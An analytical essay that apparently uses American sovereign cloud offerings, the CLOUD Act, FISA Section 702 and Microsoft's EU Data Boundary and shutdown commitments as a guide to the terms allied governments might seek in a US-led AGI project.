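# American sovereign clouds as a model for allied terms in a US-led AGI project

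## What a sovereign cloud is, and why it bears on an American AGI project

A sovereign cloud is a cloud computing service sold with guarantees meant to keep it under the customer's own jurisdiction. Many of the sellers are American. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each offer a sovereign cloud for the European Union, and Google promotes similar services there. The industry calls very large cloud companies like these hyperscalers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares how the three present their products and finds that they repeatedly promise to keep European data inside European borders and to make Europe more competitive in an industry that American firms dominate.

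The demand is fairly recent. In *Searching for European Alternatives*, Sarkar (2026) collected 22 cases from 2005 to 2025 in which European public bodies decided to leave the dominant software of the day. Before 2020 they mostly cited cost or dependence on one vendor. Later they cited digital sovereignty, and Copenhagen and Aarhus also cited uncertainty under the American administration when they announced their move in 2025. Denmark's Ministry of Digital Affairs moved in the same year. Sarkar picked the cases from press reports and government websites, so they show how the stated reasons changed but are weak evidence of how many governments have left.

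The same dependence would arise on a larger scale if the United States invited its allies to join a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work as well as people. An allied government would want certain minimum terms and would refuse to join without them. The cloud guarantees are an obvious guide to what those terms might be, because governments have already bargained over them with American suppliers. This is an inference, since no allied government appears to have published its terms for an AGI project, and whether it is sound depends a good deal on how clouds work.

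### How a cloud service works

The standard definition comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards institute. It defines a cloud as a shared pool of servers, storage, networks and applications that customers use over a network, on demand and with little human contact with the supplier. The machines are in data centres. Customers generally do not know which machine holds their work, but they may be able to specify a country or a data centre, and suppliers turn that option into a promise about where the work will be held.

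How much a customer controls depends on what it rents. A customer that rents bare servers chooses the operating system and runs its own programs. One that rents a finished application (Mell and Grance's example is web-based email) controls little beyond some user settings.

The software that controls the machines, which engineers call the control plane, creates and deletes resources and tracks who may use them. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes it from the data plane, which is the running service. The control plane starts a new server, which then runs as part of the data plane. *Appendix A* of AWS's guidance on isolating faults lists creating a role and changing a password among the jobs of the control software for accounts. In AWS's ordinary commercial cloud, that software often runs in a single American region, according to BTW Media, so a customer with servers in Frankfurt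 may depend on machines in Virginia to change a permission.

Encryption scrambles stored data so that only someone with the right key can read it, so keeping the data on a disk in Frankfurt protects little if the supplier holds the key elsewhere. The supplier's administrators also log in remotely when something breaks, and its frequent software updates change what the machines do. *Sovereignty in the digital era* (Baldoni and Di Luna, 2025) gives two examples of how far an update can reach. In 2020 attackers tampered with updates to SolarWinds, a widely used tool for managing computer systems, and through them got into thousands of organisations. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software hit more than 8 million computers and disrupted banks, airports and shops for days. A government that could compel a supplier to alter an update could reach customers' machines in the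 same way.

*Sovereign 2.0* (Stark and Wilkie, 2026) argues that location is a poor test of control. It defines the service to include account systems, monitoring, software delivery and remote support, as well as the building that houses the disks. A system can meet every rule about where data is stored while people in another country decide how it runs and who repairs it.

### What the supplier can touch in a ministry's email

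Suppose a European ministry uses Exchange Online, the hosted email service in Microsoft 365, and its mailboxes are stored in European data centres. The ministry's administrators decide who gets an account, but Microsoft runs the account system and therefore has the technical means to close accounts.

By default, Microsoft manages all the encryption keys, including the root keys. A ministry can use an option called Customer Key to supply two root keys of its own. These protect an intermediate key, which protects a separate key for each mailbox, which unlocks the mail. But Microsoft also encrypts the intermediate key with a third root key, which it keeps, so any one of the three can be used to decrypt the mail.

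Microsoft's *Learn about the availability key for Customer Key* explains that the third key exists to rescue a customer that loses its own. Only the service's code can use this key, and no employee can access it directly. If the ministry blocks its two keys, users get an error when they try to open a mailbox, but internal jobs such as indexing, virus scanning and legal searches of mailboxes can still fall back on Microsoft's key until the ministry has it deleted. The safeguard therefore depends on code that Microsoft writes and updates.

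Some access of this kind comes with the product. Microsoft explains in its overview of the option that customers who supply their own encryption keys authorise the service to use them for search and for filtering spam and malware. An earlier version added that this encryption is not designed to block Microsoft personnel from the data; a later version omits this sentence.

Engineers usually repair the service without seeing any mail. When a repair requires access to mail, the ministry can veto it through Customer Lockbox, a feature included in the E5 subscription and some add-ons. The engineer files a request, a Microsoft manager approves it, and the ministry's approver then has 12 hours to agree, or the request is refused. Access lasts at most four hours and is logged. Microsoft says Lockbox does not protect against demands from law enforcement agencies, but that it tries to redirect whoever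 is asking to the customer. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports the same gap in the version for Azure, Microsoft's general cloud platform, where emergencies and outside legal demands can lead to access without any request reaching the customer.

The ministry has no comparable veto over updates, since the customer of a finished application does not control the software. It can make the stored mail unreadable to everyone when it leaves, by revoking its keys and triggering the deletion of Microsoft's key as well, but it has no equivalent power to keep the service going.

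### Three guarantees and two kinds of order

Sovereign clouds try to improve on this ordinary arrangement by offering one or more of three guarantees. Data residency means that data stays in a named territory, and sometimes that it is processed there too. Local control means that people or companies in the customer's territory operate the service and decide who has access. Continuity of service means that the service keeps running even if the supplier or its government wants it stopped. A supplier can provide one of these in full without the others. The ministry with its mailboxes in Europe, for example, has data residency but very little of the other two.

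Two kinds of US order can weaken the guarantees. A disclosure order requires a company to hand over data it holds or can obtain. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, obliges providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever it is stored. A cut-off order, such as a sanction or an export control, requires a company to stop serving someone. In June 2026 a US order took the AI company Anthropic's top models offline. Both kinds of order bind the company, so where the machines are does not determine whether the orders apply. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) notes more generally that one country's legal mandate may apply to cloud infrastructure in another.

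A disclosure order is harder for the customer to notice than a cut-off order, which becomes obvious when people can no longer log in. Under a disclosure order the service keeps running, and the customer's government may never hear of the order because, as Baldoni and Di Luna point out, US law does not necessarily require anyone to notify that government.

The remedies differ as well. Baldoni and Di Luna argue that encryption and secure hardware can manage the risk that an untrusted supplier reads the data, but that the risk that the supplier stops supplying under geopolitical pressure is harder to mitigate. They explain the US ban on the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE in its own networks partly in those terms. This seems right, but encryption defeats a disclosure order only where the supplier's software never needs the key. In the email case, the software needs the key to filter and search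 mail.

Encryption does not protect a customer against a cut-off order. The customer needs a second supplier or its own means of running the service, and both take time to arrange. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* quotes observers who say that European governments and firms rarely manage to move a service even from one American supplier to another.

Services can also stop without any order. Baldoni and Di Luna give the example of Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, declining to extend its coverage for a Ukrainian operation against the Russian fleet in Crimea. Stark and Wilkie describe drone strikes in 2026 that hit AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and degraded services across the region. A strict residency rule can make it harder to recover from that sort of failure, because the obvious remedy is to move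 the work abroad.

### What an American AGI project would be

In an American AGI project, the US government would lead an effort to build AGI, and allied governments could join as members. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, and calls for several governments to sponsor and meaningfully oversee the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led partnership of companies and allied states carry out the most advanced training runs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a version without allies, under the US government's direct control. No project with allied members exists. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, a US programme of AI for science, which Japan joined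 in June 2026 as its first international partner. The two countries plan to spend $500 million each over five years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. AI companies have since contributed $2.4 billion of tools and computing credits, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries also endorsed a declaration on "Super Intelligence" in research, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). In US government usage, that phrase has the existing legal meaning of "artificial intelligence", because an executive order had told officials to substitute one term for the other and kept the definition, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate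 US AI Policy*.

An ally in an AGI project would be in roughly the same position as the ministry with its email. It would depend on a system that others build and update and could withdraw. A disclosure order could cover whatever the ally's officials typed into the system and the records they let it work on. A cut-off order could end the ally's access, perhaps after it had reorganised its hospitals or armed forces around the system. Allies could become partly dependent even without joining a project, since *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a US government website, already describes a policy of exporting American technology to allies "from chips to models to standards". A formal project would deepen this dependence, but it would also give allies a chance to bargain over it.

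The analogy between a sovereign cloud and an AGI project is limited because a cloud customer buys a service, while a project member may also want a say in what the project builds. Under the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), decisions that need wide agreement among the founding members include the aims that developers train into the models, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Allies would have influence over only a few such matters, and the United States would decide the rest from day to day. Data residency, local control and continuity of service would protect an ally as a user of the system, but would not give it a say in what the system is for.

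### Five questions to ask of any guarantee

The words "sovereign" and "control" are used for very different arrangements. Five questions help distinguish these arrangements, for anything from a hosted mailbox to an AGI project.

1. Where is the data? The answer has to cover logs and the text that users send to AI tools, which Stark and Wilkie warn may leave the territory while the main store stays put.
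2. Who operates the system? This includes engineers who log in from abroad, and whoever takes command in an emergency. Stark and Wilkie find that few existing frameworks say who would have that authority.
3. Who can change the software? A local operator that installs every American update without being able to inspect or refuse it controls less than its job title suggests.
4. Which US order reaches it? A service may be well defended against disclosure and wide open to a cut-off, so each kind of order needs its own answer.
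5. What still works if the American supplier stops? Engineers speak of "static stability", which AWS re:Post defines as a system's ability to carry on unchanged while something it depends on is unavailable. A server that is already running can often outlast a failure of the control software. But that design assumes a supplier that is trying to restore the service. One acting under a cut-off order could stop the running servers too, unless they stand on machines that the customer or a local company controls, and even those would last only as long as they could do without updates and repairs.

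## The CLOUD Act and other US powers to demand data

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails in Dublin. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails from its Irish data centre. It argued that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, on which the warrant rested, gave American judges no power over material abroad, and that prosecutors could ask Ireland for help under a treaty instead. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States, so no search would take place in Ireland.

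The magistrate and a district judge agreed with the government. In July 2016 a federal appeals court reversed them. It reasoned that Congress had written the 1986 law mainly to protect privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen where Microsoft seized the emails. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March, prosecutors obtained a new warrant under it, and the Court declared the case moot. Microsoft had publicly supported the bill, which also let the US government sign agreements with other governments to settle such conflicts.

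### What the Act requires

The CLOUD Act's main change is a single sentence, section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. It requires companies that provide communication services such as email, or remote storage and processing, to preserve, back up or disclose customers' data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

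That sentence settled the argument about where data is stored and left most of the 1986 law in place. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* still requires a warrant for the contents of messages that a provider has stored for 180 days or less, and in practice prosecutors get one for older contents too. The judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the material is evidence of a crime. Prosecutors can get names, payment details and login times more easily, sometimes with a subpoena that no judge has approved.

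Whether a company must produce data from abroad therefore depends mostly on whether it has "control" of the data. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) explains that the Act replaced location with this test. The phrase "possession, custody or control" comes from the rules on evidence in American lawsuits, and judges were applying the idea to foreign records long before cloud computing existed. In 1983 the appeals court that later ruled for Microsoft made the Swiss commodities firm Marc Rich produce documents from Switzerland for a grand jury, writing that "the test for the production of documents is control, not location."

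American courts disagree about what counts as control of documents. Some require that a company have a legal right to obtain them, while others ask whether it could get them in practice, which is usually easier to prove. When a subsidiary holds the documents, judges look at how much of the subsidiary the parent owns, whether the two share directors and staff, and whether documents pass between them in ordinary business. A US parent that owns all of its German subsidiary would probably meet either test.

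An independent partner is in a better position. In 1999 a federal appeals court in San Francisco refused to make an American accounting firm produce papers belonging to a Swiss firm in the same international network, because the American firm had no legal right to them. A court that asked whether the American firm had the practical ability to get the papers might have ordered it to produce them. Few published rulings apply either test to a cloud company's foreign subsidiary, so lawyers mostly argue from older cases like this one.

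### A warrant for a German agency's files

Suppose a German licensing agency keeps its files in Frankfurt with the German subsidiary of an American cloud company. A prosecutor in Virginia suspects an American manufacturer of bribing one of the agency's officials and wants the official's emails. Asking the German authorities for them under the two countries' legal assistance treaty can take months, so she gets a warrant and serves it on the parent company in the United States.

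The parent has to work out whether it controls the emails. If its American engineers can retrieve them, it does. If only the subsidiary's staff in Germany have access, the parent can still, as owner, instruct them to retrieve the emails, and an American judge would probably expect it to. German company law complicates this a little, because the subsidiary's managers must follow the owner's lawful instructions but may refuse unlawful ones.

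They would have grounds for refusing. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the subsidiary is a processor, which may handle personal data only on the agency's instructions unless European or national law requires otherwise. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as the treaty the prosecutor chose not to use. A company that transfers data unlawfully can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

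Article 48 leaves open other legal grounds for a transfer, including an exception for important reasons of public interest. European regulators read these narrowly. In July 2019, the EU's data protection bodies took the provisional view that the CLOUD Act could justify a transfer only under very strict conditions, according to a letter from Germany's federal data protection commissioner published by the transparency site FragDenStaat. The GDPR protects only personal data, so it would cover the official's emails but probably not a technical drawing in the same folder.

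The parent now faces an American order to produce the emails and a European law against producing them. The CLOUD Act lets a provider in this conflict ask the court to cancel or change the order. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026), the judge weighs both governments' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether there is a less damaging way to get it. But the provider must ask within 14 days, and can ask only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government, meaning one with a CLOUD Act agreement in force.

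Britain and Australia have such agreements. Neither Germany nor the EU appears to have one, so the German agency's supplier could not use the procedure. It could still appeal to comity, the older principle that courts should respect other countries' laws. The Act preserves that argument, but it is a weak one. In a 1987 case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not take away an American court's power to order it. A company that still refuses can be held in contempt, as Microsoft was in the Dublin case.

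The agency may not know about any of this, because a judge can forbid the provider to tell anyone about the warrant if notice would seriously jeopardise the investigation, for example because the suspect might destroy evidence. Under Justice Department policy since 2017, prosecutors should ask for no more than a year of secrecy in most cases. The Act lets a provider notify a qualifying foreign government despite a secrecy order, but this exception would not help Germany either.

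If the agency encrypted the files and alone holds the keys, however, the parent can hand over only scrambled data. The Justice Department acknowledged in its 2019 white paper on the Act that the law creates no new power to make providers decrypt data. But an AI model that answers officials' questions, like the ministry's email service, needs the readable text, so its supplier might have to hand over whatever it kept.

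### Section 702 and foreign intelligence

The CLOUD Act mostly concerns criminal investigations. American intelligence agencies have instead relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let them target foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certified their procedures each year for choosing targets and for handling and searching what they collected. A special court reviewed the procedures and could approve them for up to a year. The government then sent directives to companies, which had to help collect the targets' communications.

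Section 702 required only that the agencies seek foreign intelligence, whereas a prosecutor needs evidence of a crime. By law, foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that bears on American foreign affairs, so an official in an allied ministry could be targeted without having done anything wrong. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the agencies used Section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, and that companies that refuse to help face fines of $250,000 a day.

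The law also defined a provider broadly. Germany's data protection regulators commissioned an opinion on the definition from the American law professor Stephen Vladeck, who had earlier been an expert for Facebook in a case about transfers of European data. According to a summary by the regulators' joint body, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2022), if a company offers a communication service, even as a minor sideline, all its data can fall under Section 702. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to include most businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

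Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and Congress could not agree on how to renew it. A five-year extension and an 18-month extension both failed in the House because of Republican defections. President Trump then signed a ten-day extension to 30 April, CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal, but Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) described its prospects in the Senate as poor. The next day both chambers passed a six-week extension instead, the House by 261 votes to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). That extension ran out on 12 June, and Section 702 was automatically repealed.

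Collection did not stop, because orders already in force continue until they expire. The court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March, which the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says keeps the surveillance lawful until March 2027. A company that refused to cooperate in the meantime would probably lose in court. Yahoo refused when an earlier surveillance law lapsed in 2008, and the court ordered it to comply. Without a new law, the agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target once the certifications expire.

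This would protect a private citizen in Germany much more than a German ministry. For an individual order, the US government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the targeted account or place. The law counts any foreign government as a foreign power, including a friendly one. The Congressional Research Service also describes an exception that lets the Attorney General authorise surveillance for up to a year without a court order, if it covers only channels used exclusively by foreign powers and is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. A closed network between allied ministries might fit that description.

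### How European lawyers and American officials read these laws

Germany's interior ministry asked legal scholars at the University of Cologne whether American authorities could reach cloud data outside the United States. In a March 2025 opinion, made public through a freedom of information request, the scholars answered that the authorities could. According to Heise's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*, they concluded that the Stored Communications Act, as the CLOUD Act extended it, and Section 702 both let US authorities compel providers to hand over data from European data centres. Keeping data in Europe or using a local subsidiary does not prevent this if the American parent keeps control. The scholars add that the special court reviewed Section 702 annually in secret, and that the lack of legal remedies had led the EU's top court to strike down an earlier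 agreement on sending personal data to the United States.

Swiss lawyers have reasoned similarly. Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*, a briefing for Swiss authorities, says that either legal or factual control over the data is enough for the Act to apply. On this basis, *Verfassungs- und völkerrechtliche Vorgaben der Bekanntgabe von Personendaten ins Ausland*, an opinion for the canton of Bern, concludes that a public authority may not put personal data in an American supplier's cloud, even on servers in Switzerland, unless the data is encrypted and the authority manages the keys.

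American officials do not really dispute that the Act reaches data abroad, but they say that it did not extend US courts' jurisdiction to any new companies and that prosecutors must satisfy a judge before reading anyone's messages. Justice Department guidance from 2017 also tells prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself where practical, and to go to its cloud provider only if approaching the business would harm the investigation. Providers say they redirect demands to the customer when they can and contest those they consider unlawful.

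The two sides mostly answer different questions. The European opinions address what American law permits, and seem right about it, while the American replies address safeguards and how often the power is used. The replies are fairly convincing about ordinary criminal warrants, which would rarely concern a foreign ministry's files. They are weaker on foreign intelligence, where an allied government is an obvious target and a judge's approval of general procedures is little evidence that targeting any particular ministry was reasonable.

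### What the providers' figures leave out

AWS publishes the most reassuring figure. In 2025 it was still reporting that, since it began counting in July 2020, it had given the US government no content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. If American warrants regularly targeted European public bodies, a supplier of that size would probably have had at least one case to report.

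But the figure covers only content, so it leaves out account details and records of who contacted whom. It also leaves out anything a European customer stores in an American data centre, and it cannot include what intelligence agencies collect without asking the provider.

Figures on national security demands are much vaguer, because US law lets companies publish them only in broad ranges and after a delay. The scale also looks very different depending on whether a report counts orders or accounts. In the first half of 2013, Microsoft received fewer than 1,000 foreign intelligence orders for customers' content, but these affected between 15,000 and 15,999 accounts. The company could not say whose accounts they were, so a foreign government could not tell from the report whether its own were among them. A low count also does not limit future demands. An allied government negotiating terms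 for an AGI project would have to consider what the United States might want to know during a serious dispute, when past restraint would be a poor guide.

### The November 2026 cable and other countries' orders

The US government has begun to treat foreign worries about the Act as a threat to American exports. On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats to defend the law to foreign officials by 19 December. Reuters saw the cable, which the State Department has not published. According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), Rubio named France's SecNumCloud qualification and a proposed EU law on cloud and AI as measures that shut out American suppliers, and warned that such rules could spread. He also cited recent debates in Malaysia.

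Diplomats are to argue that American law has safeguards such as Justice Department oversight and judicial review, that many other countries have similar powers, and that nobody should equate the Act with Chinese laws that force companies to hand over data without due process or appeal. An earlier cable, which CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) covered in February, told diplomats to lobby against foreign limits on how American companies handle data, partly on the ground that such limits could interfere with AI services.

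Critics think Washington is ignoring its own part in prompting other countries' restrictions on data. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) found that a US trade report listing such restrictions in more than 30 countries never mentions the CLOUD Act as a reason for them. The report puts Canada's plan for a sovereign cloud, which Geist regards as a direct response to the Act, in the same category as China's ban on foreign cloud providers. This matters to allies beyond the cloud market, because it suggests that Washington might treat even a close partner's demand for protection from disclosure orders as a trade barrier.

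The claim that other countries have similar powers is largely true. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which most European states have joined, requires each member to be able to order people on its territory to produce computer data they control. Under a 2023 EU regulation, authorities in one member state can order a provider that does business in the EU to produce data, wherever the data is stored. Some American politicians object when foreign governments could use such powers against Americans. In a published letter, Senator Wyden asks for a review of whether a Canadian bill, C-22, would let Canada make companies such as Apple and Google help it spy on Americans. He wants any CLOUD Act agreement with Canada to prohibit this.

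In 2024 Canada's federal police obtained an order for information about accounts that the French company OVHcloud hosted on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud argued that French law made it a crime to hand such information directly to a foreign authority, and French officials told it that the request should go through the legal assistance treaty between Canada and France. In September 2025 an Ontario judge ordered the company to comply anyway, partly because it did business in Canada, and OVHcloud asked a higher court to overturn the decision.

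## Microsoft's EU Data Boundary and its promise to contest shutdown orders

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's promise to store and process European customers' data inside the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Eligible organisations get it in their contracts at no extra cost. In April 2025 Microsoft also promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud. An allied government looking for terms to copy could learn from both promises, but the Data Boundary has many exceptions, and the promise to go to court doesn't guarantee that the service would continue.

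Microsoft built the Boundary in three stages, according to Brill and Lorimer's *Microsoft completes landmark EU Data Boundary, offering enhanced data residency and transparency* (2025). From January 2023 it covered customer data in Microsoft 365, Azure and the company's main business applications. Microsoft (2025) defines customer data as everything a customer provides by using a service, including text, sound, video and images. In January 2024 the company added pseudonymised personal data, such as usage records in which a code replaces the user's name. In February 2025 it added support records, meaning the logs customers send when something breaks and the notes Microsoft's staff make on the case. Microsoft promises to store and process the first two kinds of data in Europe, but it promises only to store support records there.

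### What can still leave Europe

Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* lists transfers that the company needs to run its services, remote access by staff outside Europe, and transfers that result from customers' own actions. When someone in Vienna uses Teams to call an ordinary phone, for instance, Microsoft sends some data outside the Boundary to connect the call. Brill and Lorimer add that essential data may leave the Boundary in limited cases when a security threat needs a worldwide response.

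Remote access matters most for disclosure orders. Under the 2024 rules, an engineer abroad could read pseudonymised data through a virtual desktop. Microsoft ran the desktop on a machine inside the Boundary so that no data remained outside afterwards, but the engineer's ability to read the data may be enough to give the company control of it under American law.

Microsoft also changes the exceptions, which it lists in a dated log. In 2023 and 2024 it removed many that concerned older products. Until August 2023, for example, some emails that customers sent from its business applications passed through a platform in the United States, including their text and attachments. Most of the exceptions added since April 2024 concern AI.

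### How Copilot complicated the promise

Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft 365, sends a user's request, often with passages from the user's documents and mail, to a large language model. The model computes an answer, a step called inference. Inference can take place on another continent even when the documents are stored in Frankfurt, so a promise to store data in the EU does not guarantee that it will be processed there.

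In November 2025 Microsoft promised to keep AI processing for EU customers inside the EU Data Boundary, "except as otherwise directed by the customer". It also announced that customers in some countries, including Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden, could have Copilot requests processed in their own country during 2026. The exception soon mattered, because the customer's directions include administrator settings whose defaults Microsoft chooses.

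In spring 2026 Microsoft introduced flex routing, which lets it run inference in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand peaks. It turned the setting on by default for EU and EFTA customers who joined after 25 March. Existing customers got the same default from 17 April, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, although the setting may be off for large businesses and public bodies. Administrators can turn flex routing off to keep inference inside the Boundary even at busy times. *One year on*, an April progress report by Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, accurately said that Copilot's processing "can also take place within Europe" but did not mention the new default.

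Anthropic's Claude models followed a similar course. Microsoft brought Anthropic in as a subcontractor for Copilot in January 2026, with inference running outside the Boundary. At first Microsoft left the models off by default in the EU and did not offer them in sovereign clouds. By June it was turning them on by default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for newer European customers, although processing still took place outside the Boundary.

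This exception is due to end. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would process European customers' Claude requests inside the Boundary by the end of the year. The company plans to switch the models on by default on 9 December unless an administrator has disabled them, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026).

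For much of 2026, then, a European customer could rely on the Boundary for AI only if someone kept checking the settings. This is probably because inference needs expensive chips, and a supplier wants to use whichever ones are idle. An AGI project would have the same incentive on a larger scale. An ally that wanted data residency from it would need an agreement that explicitly covers inference and gives the ally a veto over new exceptions.

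### The French Senate hearing

Even a Boundary without exceptions would not shield data from US disclosure orders, because the CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls the data. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never hand French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux said under oath that he could not guarantee this, and added that it had never happened.

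His first answer follows from American law, and any US provider's representative in the same position should have given it. The second is harder to assess because a manager in Paris might not know about a secret intelligence demand that the company received in the United States.

Microsoft promises to challenge any government's demand for European public-sector or business data where it has a legal basis to do so. It also promises to compensate the customer's users if it discloses data in response to a demand that breaches the GDPR. Compensation would do little to help a ministry whose negotiating position had reached Washington, but the promise gives Microsoft a financial reason to contest such demands.

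Microsoft's legal basis for contesting US demands is weaker than the company suggests. Microsoft says the 2018 CLOUD Act guarantees its right to object to demands that conflict with EU law. But the EU appears to have no agreement with the US under the Act, so Microsoft would have only the weaker argument from comity, the principle that courts should respect other countries' laws.

### Data Guardian

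On 16 June 2025, six days after the hearing, Microsoft announced a feature called Data Guardian. According to *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, Microsoft engineers outside Europe who need remote access to a system holding European data must get approval from staff living in Europe, who monitor the session as it happens. The system records the session in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

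The design changed before customers began to receive it. In November 2025 Microsoft described an operator in the EU who could monitor a session and halt it if necessary. By the time the rollout began in October 2026, a European partner had the job of overseeing the logins, according to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is probably an improvement, because an independent partner's staff, unlike a Microsoft employee in Dublin, do not work for the group that received the American order.

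Data Guardian covers people who log in, but an altered software update could reach the same systems without a login. At the launch, Benjamin Schilz, who runs the European software company Wire, raised the related objection that nothing prevents the US government from making Microsoft insert a backdoor to capture encryption keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Promises to Keep European Cloud Data in Europe*.

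Schilz sells a competing product, and he overstates how settled the law is. In 2016 the FBI sought an order to make Apple write software to help unlock an iPhone, then dropped the request after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the FBI could compel Apple. But he is right that customers cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting code that Microsoft does not publish.

### Keys that the customer holds

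The June 2025 announcement also included external key management, which lets an Azure customer keep its root key on hardware that it owns or that a trusted third party runs. The service became generally available in October 2026, according to *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026).

As with Customer Key in Microsoft 365, the root key protects the keys that unlock the data. But in a typical arrangement of this kind, the root key never leaves the customer's device, so the cloud must send encrypted keys there to be decrypted. If the customer disconnects the device, the cloud can no longer unlock the data it stores. Microsoft could not unlock it under a warrant either, provided the company has kept no usable key or readable copy.

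Holding the root key does not keep data from a service that has to use it. If an official asks an AI service to summarise a draft trade offer stored under the ministry's own root key, the ministry's device releases the key and the service decrypts the draft, because the model needs readable text to summarise. While the model works, the draft is unencrypted on machines that Microsoft runs, and the request and the summary may remain in a log afterwards. The ministry could lock the stored draft by withdrawing the key the next day, but it could not take back text the service had already decrypted.

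Azure has a partial remedy called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the processor. The customer specifies which hardware and software may open the data, and the system checks for that combination before processing begins. Microsoft says this keeps out cloud providers and administrators. The customer must instead trust the chip's maker and whatever software runs in the protected area. A ministry can reasonably accept this if it wrote the software itself, but it would have more trouble approving a finished AI service whose code the supplier often changes.

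The ministry could also run a model on its own machines with Microsoft's Foundry Local, which can work fully offline. Stanciuc reported in October that Foundry Local would become generally available at a Microsoft conference in November 2026. The models that Microsoft listed for customers' own hardware in 2025 included GPT OSS, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral NeMo and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which have weights that anyone can download. The most capable American models are mostly not available in this form, so a customer that wants the most control usually has to accept a weaker model. That choice would be especially awkward for an ally in an AGI project, because access to the strongest model would be its main reason for joining.

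### What Microsoft must do if ordered to stop

None of these controls keeps a service running after a shutdown order. Microsoft addressed that risk in its European Digital Commitments of April 2025, five promises that also cover investment and cybersecurity. Three measures deal with a shutdown: a European board, a pledge to contest such orders in court, and a plan for European partners to take over.

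A board made up entirely of European nationals and operating under European law oversees Microsoft's data-centre operations in Europe. It has been in place since 26 June 2025. Microsoft says the directors are employees of Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, the Irish company that owns the group's European data-centre businesses. Microsoft has not announced any right for the directors to refuse an instruction from the American parent. Even if they wanted to keep the data centres open, they would still depend on the parent for software and updates.

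Microsoft has promised that if any government orders it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it will "promptly and vigorously contest" the order by all available legal means, including a lawsuit. It also promised to put this commitment in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and to make it binding on Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel reported in April 2026 that it had done so. Binding the parent company is valuable because a US order would probably be addressed to it. If Microsoft complied without contesting the order, a government with this clause in its contract would have a claim for breach.

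Microsoft could contest a shutdown order in court, lose, and still have kept its promise. It might also have to stop the service while the case was pending, unless a judge suspended the order. An order to shut down European data centres plainly counts as an order to cease "cloud operations in Europe", but a sanction that requires Microsoft to close one official's account might not. Microsoft made the promise to national governments and the Commission, so a city or a hospital would have to check whether its own contract includes it.

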